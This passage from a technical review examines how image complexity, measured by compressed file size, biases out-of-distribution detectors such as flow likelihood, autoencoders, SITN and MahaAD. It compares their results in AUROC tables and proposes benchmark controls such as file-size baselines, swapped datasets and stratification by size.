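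Both methods treat unusually low or high complexity as evidence that an image is OOD, so they also flag ID images that are very simple or very busy. When Bomatter and colleagues collected the 150 highest-scoring images from the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets, most of the images selected by typicality and DoSE were from CIFAR-10, the ID dataset. Typicality gave its highest scores to CIFAR-10 images with plain backgrounds. A detector set to flag only the most extreme images would therefore raise mostly false alarms, even though its AUROC is about 0.8.

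### A mixture over file size and latent likelihood

Osada and colleagues use compressed size as a separate input to the detector. For each of 1,024 ID training images, they calculate the JPEG2000 size and the latent term of a flow's log-likelihood. They fit a Gaussian mixture with three components to these pairs. A test image's score is its log density under the mixture, and a low score marks it as OOD. They leave out the Jacobian term because it depends on the architecture and requires heavy computation for some flows.

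The method assumes that OOD images fall outside the region that ID images occupy in this two-dimensional space. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as ID. ResFlow and iResNet are flows with a limit on how much they can stretch the space around an image. PixelCNN++ has no separate latent term, so the method uses its full log-likelihood instead.

| Model | SVHN | CelebA | TinyImageNet | Noise averaged over 4-pixel blocks |
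|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 0.915 | 0.832 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| ResFlow | 0.935 | 0.999 | 0.935 | 1.000 |
| iResNet | 0.875 | 0.623 | 0.620 | 0.108 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.953 | 0.757 | 0.749 | 1.000 |

No architecture performs best in every case. ResFlow leads on both sets of photographs, but with SVHN as the ID dataset it scored below 0.60 on pictures of towers from LSUN. Osada and colleagues also used OOD data to choose the flows, rejecting two others partly because their plots showed too much overlap between ID and OOD datasets.

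The logarithm of the mixture's density splits exactly into two parts:

log p(size, latent) = log p(size) + log p(latent | size)

The last term corrects for complexity because it is low when the latent term is unusual for an image of that size. The term log p(size), however, is low whenever the file size itself is unusual, regardless of what the model has learned, so a difference in complexity between the datasets can improve the detector's results.

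Osada and colleagues don't report the two parts separately, but their other results suggest that file size accounts for much of the mixture's performance on SVHN. The latent-length test alone is at chance there. By the earlier estimate from PNG sizes, a two-sided test on file size alone should reach about 0.86, so the mixture's 0.915 with Glow is a modest improvement on a detector with no trained model. Adding file size didn't help on CelebA, where file sizes overlap with CIFAR-10's. Glow's mixture scored 0.832 there, compared with 0.895 for the latent-length test.

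### A penalty on both sides of the average

S loses accuracy when the OOD images are more complex than the ID images. The detector in *Resultant* tries to prevent this with a complexity term that is largest for images of average ID complexity and decreases as images become simpler or more complex than that.

It measures complexity with a singular value decomposition, which writes an image as a sum of simple patterns. Let n be the number of patterns needed to reproduce the image to a fixed accuracy, and n_ID the representative number for the ID data. Then

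C(x) = n / n_ID if n is below n_ID

C(x) = (2n_ID − n) / n_ID otherwise

If n_ID is 10, an image that needs 5 patterns has a C of 0.5, one that needs 10 has a C of 1, and one that needs 15 has a C of 0.5. The detector multiplies C by a constant and adds the result to the log-likelihood. The constant makes the added term's average on ID images equal to their average code length. The detector classifies images with a low total as OOD.

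The detector corrects for complexity below the ID average but treats complexity above it as evidence that an image is OOD. Suppose that code length is proportional to n and that ID images average a bits, with a C close to 1. Their total is then about −a + a = 0. An image half as complex has a total of −0.5a + 0.5a, which is also 0, so its simplicity gives it no advantage. An image one and a half times as complex as the average has a total of −1.5a + 0.5a = −a. Its long code already made it look OOD, and the penalty doubles the effect.

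The penalty doesn't guarantee that C is at least as high on average for ID images as for OOD images, although *Resultant* presents it as a simple way to ensure this. For example, if half the ID images need 5 patterns and half need 15, their average C is 0.5, while OOD images that all need 10 have a C of 1. Typicality tests have the same weakness when the OOD dataset is less varied than the ID dataset.

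The full detector also replaces the VAE's standard Gaussian prior, the assumed distribution of its hidden variables, with a distribution fitted to the encodings of the training images. The standard prior can also cover the encodings of OOD images, in which case it does little to lower their likelihood. The table shows the AUROC with each change alone and with both.

| Benchmark pair | Likelihood | New prior | Complexity term | Both |
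|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.249 | 0.396 | 0.878 | 0.945 |
| FashionMNIST to MNIST | 0.235 | 0.897 | 0.341 | 0.992 |
| CelebA to CIFAR-10 | 0.278 | 0.695 | 0.733 | 0.756 |
| CIFAR-10 to CelebA | 0.572 | 0.709 | 0.690 | 0.712 |
| SVHN to CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The combination matches or beats likelihood on every pair, including SVHN to CIFAR-10, where several other corrections make detection worse. Most of the gain comes from the complexity term on CIFAR-10 to SVHN and from the prior on FashionMNIST to MNIST. The complexity term may do poorly on MNIST because it can rate slanted pen strokes as complex even though they compress well. A horizontal or vertical line needs only one pattern, but a diagonal line needs about as many as it has pixels.

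Gains were smaller on several other datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.531 to 0.630 on a collection of scene photographs. On German road signs, it rose from 0.395 to 0.530, which is still close to chance.

### Testing latent noise for normality and independence

Bomatter and colleagues' method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), does not use the likelihood. It starts from a continuous flow trained by flow matching to turn Gaussian noise into ID images. Running the flow backward turns a test image into a latent vector with one element per pixel value, 3,072 in all. If the flow is accurate and the image is from the ID source, these elements should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and there are enough of them to test this statistically on a single image.

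The Anderson–Darling statistic tests whether the elements have the right distribution. With the D elements sorted from smallest to largest, it is

A = −D − (1/D) Σ (2i − 1) [ln Φ(z_i) + ln(1 − Φ(z_{D+1−i}))]

where the sum runs over i from 1 to D and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A is large if the elements have the wrong mean, variance or shape of distribution.

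To test for independence, SITN computes the power spectrum of the latent vector, which measures the strength of each frequency. It then divides the spectrum's standard deviation by its mean to get the coefficient of variation (CV). The CV should be close to 1 for independent Gaussian noise. Repeating patterns raise the CV by concentrating power in a few frequencies.

Each statistic can detect changes that the other misses. Sorting the elements of a latent vector would push CV far above 1 but leave A unchanged, and a test of the vector's length would also miss the sorting. Doubling every element would raise A but leave CV unchanged.

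To combine the statistics, SITN converts each to a quantile, the share of held-out ID images with an equal or lower value, and takes the larger of the two:

SITN(x) = max(F_A(A), F_CV(CV))

An image thus gets a high score if either statistic is unusual. The maximum needs its own calibration because, if the statistics were independent, a threshold of 0.95 would flag 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%, of ID images. Bomatter and colleagues therefore set the threshold on a separate part of the held-out data. They prove a bound on the false positive rate, but it is loose for datasets of this size. With 5,000 held-out images and 95% confidence, the actual rate could be as high as about 20% when the nominal rate is 5%. In their test on CIFAR-10, the actual rates were close to the nominal ones.

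An inaccurate flow doesn't invalidate this calibration, but it can cause SITN to miss more OOD images. The method also misses any OOD image whose latent vector passes both tests, since the two statistics can't detect every departure from independent Gaussian noise.

The table gives AUROCs for the flow-matching models.

| Benchmark pair | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
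| CIFAR-10 to CelebA | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN to CIFAR-10 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN to CelebA | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA to CIFAR-10 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA to SVHN | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

SITN does well on CIFAR-10 and SVHN whichever of the two is the training set, which a score that merely favored simple or complex images could not do. Its weakest result is an AUROC of 0.671 with CIFAR-10 as the training set and CelebA as the out-of-distribution set, a pair on which most of the other corrections also score poorly. The way SITN combines its statistics contributes to the results, since replacing the maximum with DoSE's sum of log densities lowered the AUROC to 0.915 on SVHN and 0.615 on CelebA.

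The corruption tests on CIFAR-10-C, which showed that likelihood performs poorly on blurred images, also compare the other methods. The table averages results over the same four kinds of noise and four kinds of blur as before.

| Method | Noise | Blur | Reduced contrast | JPEG compression | All 19 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Typicality | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
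| DoSE | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| SITN | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

The difference between scores on noise and blur is 0.77 for likelihood but 0.15 for SITN, so SITN depends much less on whether a corruption adds or removes detail. However, DoSE detects reduced contrast and Gaussian blur better than SITN does, and likelihood detects Gaussian noise perfectly while SITN scores 0.91. Of the two statistics, Anderson–Darling is more sensitive to brightness, and CV is better at detecting motion blur and pixelation.

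Bomatter and colleagues also plotted each method's score against PNG size for CIFAR-10 test images, using a model trained on CIFAR-10. They fitted a quadratic curve to each plot, which can capture a score that rises at both small and large file sizes. Likelihood, typicality and DoSE depended strongly on file size. SITN did not, and they conclude that it has no complexity bias.

The failure cases reported by Bomatter and colleagues support a narrower conclusion. Images with large areas of constant background get high Anderson–Darling values because the flow leaves a visible trace of the flat area in the latent vector. This happens with both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, so SITN wrongly flags some plain ID images. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the U-Net architecture is the cause. A small group of such images would hardly affect a curve fitted to the whole test set, but it can greatly affect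 results at a threshold that flags only the highest scores. Still, most of SITN's 150 highest-scoring images were OOD, which was not true of the other methods.

The same flaw could raise SITN's benchmark scores when the OOD images have more flat background than the ID images. SITN has no explicit complexity term, but it would still be using a form of simplicity as evidence that an image is OOD. The paper gives results for each statistic alone only for the corruptions. The same results for CIFAR-10 to SVHN would help show how much of the 0.946 comes from flat backgrounds.

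## Complexity effects in detectors that do not use likelihood

Many OOD detectors do not use likelihood. Some score an image by how badly a model reconstructs it, and others by how far its learned features lie from those of the training images. Simple images tend to score as in-distribution under reconstruction error, much as they do under likelihood. There is less evidence that complexity affects detectors based on learned features, and most of it is indirect.

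### Why simple images are easy to reconstruct

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the bottleneck, and rebuilds the image from that list. It learns to do this on ID images only, so a large reconstruction error is supposed to mark an image as OOD. But the error also depends on how much detail the image contains. Suppose the bottleneck held only the average color of each 4 by 4 block of pixels. The squared error would then be the variance within the blocks, which is zero for a constant-color image and large for a photograph of gravel, even if every training image showed gravel.

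Diffusion models have the same problem, as Javid and colleagues prove. Their detector adds noise to an image x to get x_t = αx + βε, where ε is Gaussian noise, and measures how well the model recovers x. The best possible denoiser returns the average of all clean ID images that could have produced x_t, weighted by their probability. For images from an OOD source q, its average squared error splits into two parts:

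V(q) + (β⁴/α²) · average of ‖∇log p_t − ∇log q_t‖²

Here V(q) is the error of the best denoiser for q, and p_t and q_t are the densities of noisy ID and OOD images. The second part is the extra error from using a denoiser meant for the ID source, which is zero for ID images.

V corresponds to entropy in the likelihood identity, and the mismatch corresponds to the KL divergence. OOD images that are easy enough to denoise can therefore have a lower error than ID images. The result assumes a perfect denoiser, so better training would not remove the problem. In Rao and Moyer's membership tests, reconstruction error rose strongly with compressed size.

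An autoencoder can reconstruct an anomaly with low error even if the anomaly is not simple. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that this can happen when anomalies lie between groups of normal data or outside the range of the training data.

### The swapped test on particle jets

The clearest test of complexity bias in an autoencoder comes from particle physics. *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics* (Finke, Krämer and colleagues, 2021) used 40 by 40 pixel images of jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Ordinary jets, from light quarks or gluons, concentrate their energy near the center. Jets from top quarks usually have three prongs and more nonzero pixels.

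An autoencoder trained on ordinary jets detected top jets, as earlier papers had reported. The same architecture trained on top jets did worse than chance at detecting ordinary jets. Reconstruction error rose with the number of nonzero pixels in both cases. Even among images with the same number of nonzero pixels, the autoencoder trained on top jets reconstructed ordinary jets better than top jets.

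Finke and colleagues trace part of this bias to weak reconstruction. Their autoencoder learned to reproduce the few brightest pixels but not most of the dimmer ones, so it missed the more complex structure of top jets. After they changed the scaling of the pixel intensities and the loss function, one setup could detect either kind of jet. The bias in their detector was therefore at least partly fixable, but they stress that a powerful detector for any anomaly still doesn't exist.

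### Restoring degraded images

Liu and Zeng (2023), in *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection by restoring lossy inputs with variational autoencoder*, add a compressed-size term to a reconstruction score. They shrink each training image to a quarter of its width and height, enlarge it again, and train a VAE to restore the original. If x̃ is the degraded image, x′ the restored one and e the error between two images, their error-reduction score is

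ER(x) = e(x, x̃) − e(x, x′) + λ[L(x) − L(x̃)]

A high ER marks an image as ID, because the VAE should improve familiar images the most. The first two terms alone can be misleading, since an image that loses more when degraded has more room to improve. The last term is the drop in PNG size after degradation, which is small for simple images and so makes them look more OOD.

The table compares ER with the VAE's likelihood, using CIFAR-10 as ID. The last column repeats the results of the smaller-file rule derived from Serrà and colleagues' experiments.

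| OOD dataset | VAE likelihood | ER | Smaller file means OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.015 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 0.000 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.032 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| SVHN | 0.209 | 0.954 | 0.923 |
| CelebA | 0.676 | 0.621 | 0.586 |
| LSUN | 0.833 | 0.654 | – |
| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Except on noise, ER scores within 0.04 of the file-size rule wherever both have a result. It does worse than plain likelihood on CelebA and LSUN. Its average of 0.886 is high largely because four of the seven datasets are much simpler than CIFAR-10. ER probably detects noise because the VAE can't restore it. Liu and Zeng say that the complexity term isn't needed when the sum of the first two terms is negative.

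Average performance was worst with λ at 0, so the complexity term matters. The VAE's training also matters, since an ordinary VAE that hadn't learned to restore images averaged only 0.523. But this result doesn't cleanly separate the effect of training from that of the complexity term, because an ordinary VAE often fails to improve the degraded image, and in those cases the complexity term may not apply.

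### READ's complexity coefficient

*READ* (2023) combines an autoencoder with a classifier trained on class labels, so its detector isn't unsupervised. The detector scores an image by adding its reconstruction error to its distance from the nearest class, both measured in the classifier's feature space. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Jiang, Ge and colleagues found that simpler OOD images had low reconstruction errors, those of similar complexity were hard to distinguish from ID images, and only more complex ones had clearly higher errors.

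Their correction uses the range of compressed sizes in the training set, excluding the smallest 5% and the largest 5%. It halves the reconstruction error of any test image whose compressed size is within this range and leaves other errors unchanged. An unusual file size therefore counts as evidence that an image is OOD, as in a two-sided test. About one in ten ID images should also fall outside the range and not have their error halved.

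The coefficient helps modestly. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it reduced the share of OOD images wrongly accepted from 37.6% to 33.3%, averaged over nine datasets. (The paper's text gives the reduction as 5.6%, which doesn't match its table.) When the detector also slightly perturbed each input, a standard technique, the share fell only from 29.9% to 28.5%.

The coefficient can't separate images whose file sizes overlap. The full detector scored 0.975 on SVHN, but only 0.792 on CIFAR-100 and 0.807 on Places365, whose average PNG sizes are within about 1% of CIFAR-10's. But similar average complexity doesn't always make detection hard. The detector scored 0.980 on Textures, which has a bit ratio of 0.95.

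### Mahalanobis distance on pretrained features

In their comparison of detectors over 73 experiments, Doorenbos and colleagues found that the best overall was MahaAD, which uses neither likelihood nor reconstruction. It passes each image through a network already trained on ImageNet and averages each layer's features over the image. For each layer it computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the training images' features f, and then scores a test image by its Mahalanobis distance:

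s(f) = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

MahaAD's OOD score is the sum of an image's Mahalanobis distances over the network's layers. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹, the inverse covariance of the training features, gives the most weight to directions in which the training images hardly vary, which Doorenbos and colleagues call invariants. The table shows the average AUROC for each group of experiments, with MahaAD run on two different pretrained networks.

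| Group of experiments | Glow likelihood | Complexity-corrected Glow | MahaAD, ResNet-101 | MahaAD, EfficientNet-b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 against the rest | 0.538 | 0.557 | 0.924 | 0.951 |
| Defective objects | 0.820 | 0.736 | 0.913 | 0.944 |
| Medical images | 0.558 | 0.651 | 0.757 | 0.768 |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.088 | 0.950 | 0.943 | 0.962 |
| Changes of visual style | 0.345 | 0.658 | 0.786 | 0.838 |
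| Mean over the 73 experiments | 0.539 | 0.636 | 0.868 | 0.901 |

The complexity-corrected score comes close to MahaAD only on CIFAR-10 to SVHN, and even that result is doubtful. Doorenbos and colleagues took the AUROC of 0.950 from earlier work, but their own runs of the method used PNG, for which the originally reported AUROC was 0.787. On defective objects, the correction made Glow's detection worse.

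The comparison isn't entirely even. MahaAD received images at 224 by 224 pixels or larger, while Glow received them at 32 by 32, a resolution that can erase small defects. MahaAD's features also depend on ImageNet's labels, although its fitting step uses only unlabeled ID images.

The one-class experiments are the best evidence that MahaAD does more than measure complexity. A fixed preference for simple or complex images would average 0.5 on them, but MahaAD scored 0.924 or better. Its weighting may also reduce the influence of complexity. If the training images vary widely in complexity, feature directions that follow complexity have a high variance and get little weight. If the training images were all plain, those directions would hardly vary, and the detector would weight them heavily.

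Other detectors built on learned features do much worse when the OOD images are simple. DN2 measures the distance from an image to its two nearest training images, using features from one layer of the same ResNet-101. On CIFAR-10 to SVHN, it scored 0.574, compared with MahaAD's 0.943. Doorenbos and colleagues also report results for Quickdraw, a collection of line drawings. Of the detectors in the table below, MSCL fine-tunes a pretrained network, and SSD learns its features from the ID images alone.

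| Detector | Photographs to line drawings | Infographics to line drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Glow likelihood | 0.032 | 0.007 |
| Complexity-corrected Glow | 0.899 | 0.941 |
| MahaAD, ResNet-101 | 0.729 | 0.923 |
| DN2 | 0.504 | 0.751 |
| MSCL | 0.338 | 0.919 |
| SSD | 0.403 | 0.351 |

With photographs as ID, MSCL and SSD fell below chance, and the complexity-corrected score beat MahaAD. But a complexity gap alone can't explain the pattern, so the features a network has learned must matter too. Glow's near-zero scores suggest that the drawings are much simpler than both ID datasets, yet MSCL detects the drawings well with only one of those datasets as ID.

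### What has changed since 2022

Recent diffusion-based detectors have moved away from reconstruction error, partly for speed, since reconstructing an image can take many sampling steps. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes a shift toward methods that use only the step-by-step noising of the image. Another motive is to avoid complexity bias. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) combines likelihood with 18 features of the path between data and noise, and concludes that this bypasses the bias. It cites an earlier image detector based on such paths as resistant to the bias, but this resistance is not settled for images, given how strongly resizing affected DiffPath's scores.

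Javid and colleagues' DUO, from November 2026, keeps reconstruction error but adds a measure of how strongly the features inside the denoiser respond to small changes to a noisy image in several random directions. It standardizes both signals on ID images and takes their weighted average. DUO raised the average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the best earlier method, Shoushtari and colleagues' EigenScore, and ran more than 30 times faster.

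Two features of DUO's design limit the influence of complexity. Its main benchmark tests every pair of datasets in both directions, which cancels any fixed preference for simple or complex images. DUO also chooses the layer it measures by testing how well each separates ID images from rotated or flipped copies, which have almost the same complexity as the originals. The response could still depend on complexity, and plotting it against PNG size within a single dataset would show whether it does.

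DUO's benchmark differs from Doorenbos and colleagues' 73 experiments, so its gains don't show whether diffusion detectors have overtaken MahaAD.

### Classifiers trained on labels

Complexity also affects detectors built on labeled classifiers, but often in the other direction. Lin and colleagues attached five exits to a classifier at increasing depths, each with its own OOD score. Their method, MOOD, divides an image's PNG size by the largest size in the ID data and uses the result to choose an exit, so simpler images use earlier exits. With CIFAR-100 as ID, early exits worked best on simple datasets such as FashionMNIST, and deeper exits worked best on complex datasets such as iSUN.

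MOOD's main benefit was that it needed about 24% less computation than always using the last exit. Its AUROC averaged 0.851 over ten datasets, compared with 0.845 for always using the last exit and 0.853 for always using the fourth.

*Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* places a separate detector at each layer and uses the highest score. It concludes that complex OOD images are harder to detect. With CIFAR-10 as ID and a VGG-16 network, its method scored 0.873 on LSUN and 0.884 on TinyImageNet, but 0.973 on SVHN and 0.999 on constant-color images. But with CIFAR-100 as ID, three of the four older methods in the comparison did worst on constant-color images, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.63.

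The complex datasets in this comparison are also the most similar in content to CIFAR, which could make them harder to detect regardless of complexity. How images are resized also matters. Jiang and colleagues scored 0.983 on a shrunken LSUN from an older benchmark, while the layer study shrank its images with a smoother method to avoid jagged artifacts.

### Simple images and simple features

Research on classifiers also uses the term "simplicity bias", but there it means that a network relies on features that are easy to learn, however complex the image is. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) attributes some errors on near-OOD images to this bias. In its example, a classifier trained to recognize dogs but not sharks is given an ocean scene containing both. The classifier focuses on the dog, ignores the odd combination,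 and makes its prediction with 52.9% confidence.

Their method splits the image's features into parts that roughly match objects, classifies each part, and checks whether that combination of classes occurred in training. In the example, this reduced the confidence to 20.8%. On their main benchmark, it raised the average AUROC by 2.13 percentage points with one network and 0.71 with another. The gains fit their explanation, but they could also come from the method's change to how the detector calculates its score.

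The simplicity of an image can differ from the simplicity of the cues needed to classify it. A cluttered photograph may contain one easy cue, such as a patch of fur, while a plain line drawing may take a subtle judgment of shape to classify. Compressed size measures only the complexity of the image, so subtracting it wouldn't stop a network from relying on an easy cue. Even a network that used every object in a scene could give simple images systematically lower OOD scores.

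### Direct tests and assumptions

A direct test of whether complexity affects a detector's scores is to compare the two among images from the same source, or to change an image's complexity and score it again. Benchmark AUROCs are weaker evidence because the datasets also differ in content. The strength of the evidence varies widely between families of detectors.

| Family | Evidence on complexity | Result |
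|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder reconstruction | Direct: error against nonzero pixels, plus swapped datasets | Strong bias toward simple images |
| Diffusion or flow reconstruction | Direct: error against compressed size, plus a proof | Strong bias toward simple images |
| Tests on a flow's latent noise | Direct: Bomatter and colleagues' plots against PNG size | Little overall dependence, but false alarms on flat backgrounds |
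| Mahalanobis distance on pretrained features | Indirect: one-class experiments and benchmark pairs | More than a fixed preference, but dependence on complexity unmeasured |
| Diffusion paths and feature sensitivity | Indirect: benchmark scores | Resistance mostly assumed |
| Labeled classifiers | Indirect: datasets ordered by complexity | Complex images often harder, with exceptions |

I-JEPA's density rankings followed compressed size within CIFAR-10, but DINOv2's did not, so one can't assume that learned features in general are free of complexity effects. The missing test for MahaAD would be to plot its distances for CIFAR-10 test images against their PNG sizes, which requires no new training.

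## Building comparisons that control for complexity

Benchmark designers first have to decide whether a change in image complexity should count as novelty, because the appropriate controls depend on the answer. Researchers disagree about whether it should.

### What should count as out-of-distribution

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue that only a change in meaning should count as an anomaly. A useful detector would flag a new kind of object, but not a different camera or stronger image compression. The task determines which changes carry meaning. A bed in a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognizes objects should still identify the bed. Ahmed and Courville therefore object to OOD tests that don't state a task, including tests of density models.

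A very simple model can score well on the usual benchmarks. A mixture of three Gaussians fitted to CIFAR-10's pixel values doesn't represent shapes, but when its likelihood was used to detect OOD images, its average precision (the share of flagged images that really are anomalies, averaged over thresholds) was between 96.8% and 99.8% on four of five OOD datasets. When the anomalies were held-out classes of CIFAR-10, it averaged 11.2%, close to the roughly 10% expected from guessing.

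On the fifth dataset, cropped LSUN, the pixel model reached only 58.1%. Most of these crops are plain, and a threshold on edge strength reached about 87.5%. Two crude rules, one for each direction, would therefore handle all five datasets. Lin and colleagues' file sizes fit this pattern. Cropped LSUN has a bit ratio of 0.66, while shrunken LSUN and iSUN, which the pixel model detected almost perfectly, have ratios of 1.19 and 1.18. The pixel model ignores how pixels are arranged, so it probably responds to contrast rather than to compressibility itself.

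Other researchers define the detection target more broadly. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) lists corrupted data, sensor failures and poor lighting among the inputs that a deployed system should catch. For example, an out-of-focus camera produces simpler images of familiar objects, and a classifier may misread them, so a drop in complexity would be a useful warning.

Existing benchmarks differ on whether blurred images count as OOD. Bomatter and colleagues count artificially blurred CIFAR-10 images as OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a "full-spectrum" test that counts corrupted ImageNet photographs as ID, because a blurry photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Flagging blur as OOD is therefore correct in the first test but an error in the second.

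Probability density can't always identify what people would call an anomaly. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) gives an example in which about one pixel in a thousand is white and nearly all the others are shades of black. Most people would call the white pixels anomalies. But the black pixels are spread over a region of color space 1,000 times larger, so the density is about the same in both regions. A detector using the true density would therefore treat white and black pixels alike.

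An invertible change of representation, such as storing brightness on a logarithmic scale, keeps all the information in an image but divides its density by the amount of local stretching. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, with the right stretching, the densities can follow almost any ranking of the images. Their proof covers continuous data, and digital pixel values are discrete, but they argue that arbitrary choices of categories cause a similar problem for discrete data.

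Le Lan and Dinh recommend stating prior knowledge about anomalies openly. One way is to divide the ID density by a background density, which serves as an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. A change of coordinates stretches both densities equally, so its effect cancels in the ratio. A compressor is one of the options they mention for the background. The complexity-corrected score is a ratio of this kind and doesn't count complexity alone as evidence of an anomaly, whereas a typicality test does count an unusual amount of complexity. Le Lan and Dinh don't say which target is better, but their argument implies that testers must choose one.

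The table shows how the choice affects the use of each control.

| Control | If complexity counts as a shift | If only content counts |
|---|---|---|
| File-size detector | A baseline to beat | A measure of how easy the pair is without any knowledge of content |
| Both directions | Checks that the detector catches simpler and more complex images | Checks for a fixed preference for simple or complex images |
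| Score against file size within the ID set | Shows which normal images cause false alarms | Shows whether complexity affects the score |
| AUROC among images of equal size | Optional, since it removes part of the shift | The main result |
| Corrupted ID images | The detector should flag them | The detector should accept them |

### File size as a reported baseline

The easiest control is to report how complex the images are and how well file size alone separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution images. The tester should compress the same pixels that the model receives. Bomatter and colleagues, for example, measured PNG size after resizing the images and before normalizing the color channels. A useful report gives the mean and standard deviation of L(x) for each dataset, along with the compressor and its settings.

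An evaluation should report two file-size AUROCs alongside the detector's. The first uses L(x) directly as the score, and the evaluation should specify whether high or low values count as OOD. The second uses the two-sided file-size rule, which is a fair comparison for an unsupervised detector because it needs no OOD images.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 to SVHN is only slightly better than the smaller-file rule, which scores 0.923. The same AUROC on CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, where the rule scores 0.517, would be strong evidence that the detector uses something other than file size.

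Results with narrow confidence intervals still need a baseline. The 95% intervals in Bomatter and colleagues' main comparison stay within 0.008 of the AUROC. They reflect the uncertainty from sampling a limited number of images, but a larger sample would have the same difference in complexity.

File size also misses some crude cues. Ahmed and Courville's pixel model reached 99.0% average precision on shrunken TinyImageNet, but file size was close to chance on the version that Serrà and colleagues used. The two versions may have been resized differently. A second baseline that uses only pixel values would catch some of these cues.

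### What swapping the datasets can reveal

Each pair of datasets can be tested in both directions, with each dataset serving once as the training set. This exposes a detector that always scores simple images as more normal than complex ones, or the reverse, because that bias can help in only one direction. A detector that does well in both directions must therefore use something about its training set.

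A detector that does well in both directions when the in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution datasets are swapped could still be relying on complexity. A two-sided baseline, which scores each image by how far its file size is from the ID average, does equally well in both directions if file sizes vary equally in both datasets. Swapping the datasets can't expose this kind of dependence, so a two-sided detector also needs to be compared with this baseline.

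Testers should report the AUROC for each direction separately, because an average can conceal a detector's strong preference for one kind of image. A detector with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.10 has the same average, 0.54, as a detector that scores 0.54 in both directions and detects almost nothing.

### Score against file size within the ID set

One control for complexity needs no OOD data. Bomatter and colleagues plot the OOD scores of held-out ID images against the images' compressed sizes, fit a curve, and report R², the share of the variation in scores that the curve accounts for.

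Even a curved fit can miss a problem that affects few images. A tester can check for this by choosing the threshold that flags 5% of ID images, sorting all the ID images into ten equal groups by file size, and counting the false alarms in each group. If the detector flags 32% of the simplest group and 2% of every other group, the overall rate is still 5%, but images in the simplest group are 16 times as likely as the others to cause a false alarm.

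A dependence on file size isn't always a fault. If airplane photographs tend to be plain, a detector that finds airplanes unusual because of their shape will also give plain images higher scores. Repeating the check within each class reduces this problem when class labels are available. Another option is to vary the complexity of the same photographs, as Osada and colleagues did.

The check also covers only the file sizes that occur in the ID set. A detector whose scores don't depend on size within that range could behave differently on much simpler or more complex images.

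### Comparing images of equal size

Stratification is a standard way to control for a confound. Researchers split the data into groups in which the confounding variable is nearly constant, then compare within each group. Here, a tester can group images of similar compressed size and compute the AUROC within each group. Finke and colleagues did something similar with particle jets by comparing images with the same number of nonzero pixels.

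The next table gives an invented example with 1,000 images from each dataset. It compares the smaller-file rule with a trained detector.

| Compressed size in bits per dimension | ID images | OOD images | AUROC of smaller-file rule | AUROC of detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 50 | 400 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 4 to 5 | 200 | 400 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 5 to 6 | 450 | 150 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Above 6 | 300 | 50 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
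| All images together | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Across all images, the rule and the detector have the same AUROC. Within the bands, the rule is close to chance, while the detector still separates most ID and OOD images.

To combine the bands into one number, the tester can weight each band by its number of ID–OOD pairs. The first band has 50 × 400 = 20,000 pairs, and the others have 80,000, 67,500 and 15,000. The weighted averages are 0.53 for the rule and 0.79 for the detector. These 182,500 pairs are 18% of the million used in the ordinary AUROC. The other 82% compare images from different bands.

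The rule scores slightly above 0.5 within the bands because file sizes still vary a little inside each one. A band is too wide if file size alone still separates the datasets within it, so the rule is also a useful check on the bands.

The tester should also state how much of each dataset the comparison covers. In the example, each of the outer bands has only 50 images from one of the datasets, so its AUROC is uncertain. If the tester keeps only the bands with at least 100 images from each dataset, the shared range is 4 to 6 bits per dimension, which includes 65% of the ID images and 55% of the OOD images. In that range, the weighted averages are 0.54 for the rule and 0.79 for the detector.

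Matching is a stricter version in which the tester pairs each OOD image with an ID image from the same band and discards any image without a partner. In the example, this leaves 50 + 200 + 150 + 50 = 450 images from each dataset.

The matched ID images are simpler than is typical of their dataset, and the matched OOD images are more complex. Images below 5 bits per dimension make up 25% of the full ID set but 56% of the matched one. In the OOD set, matching reduces their share from 80% to 56%.

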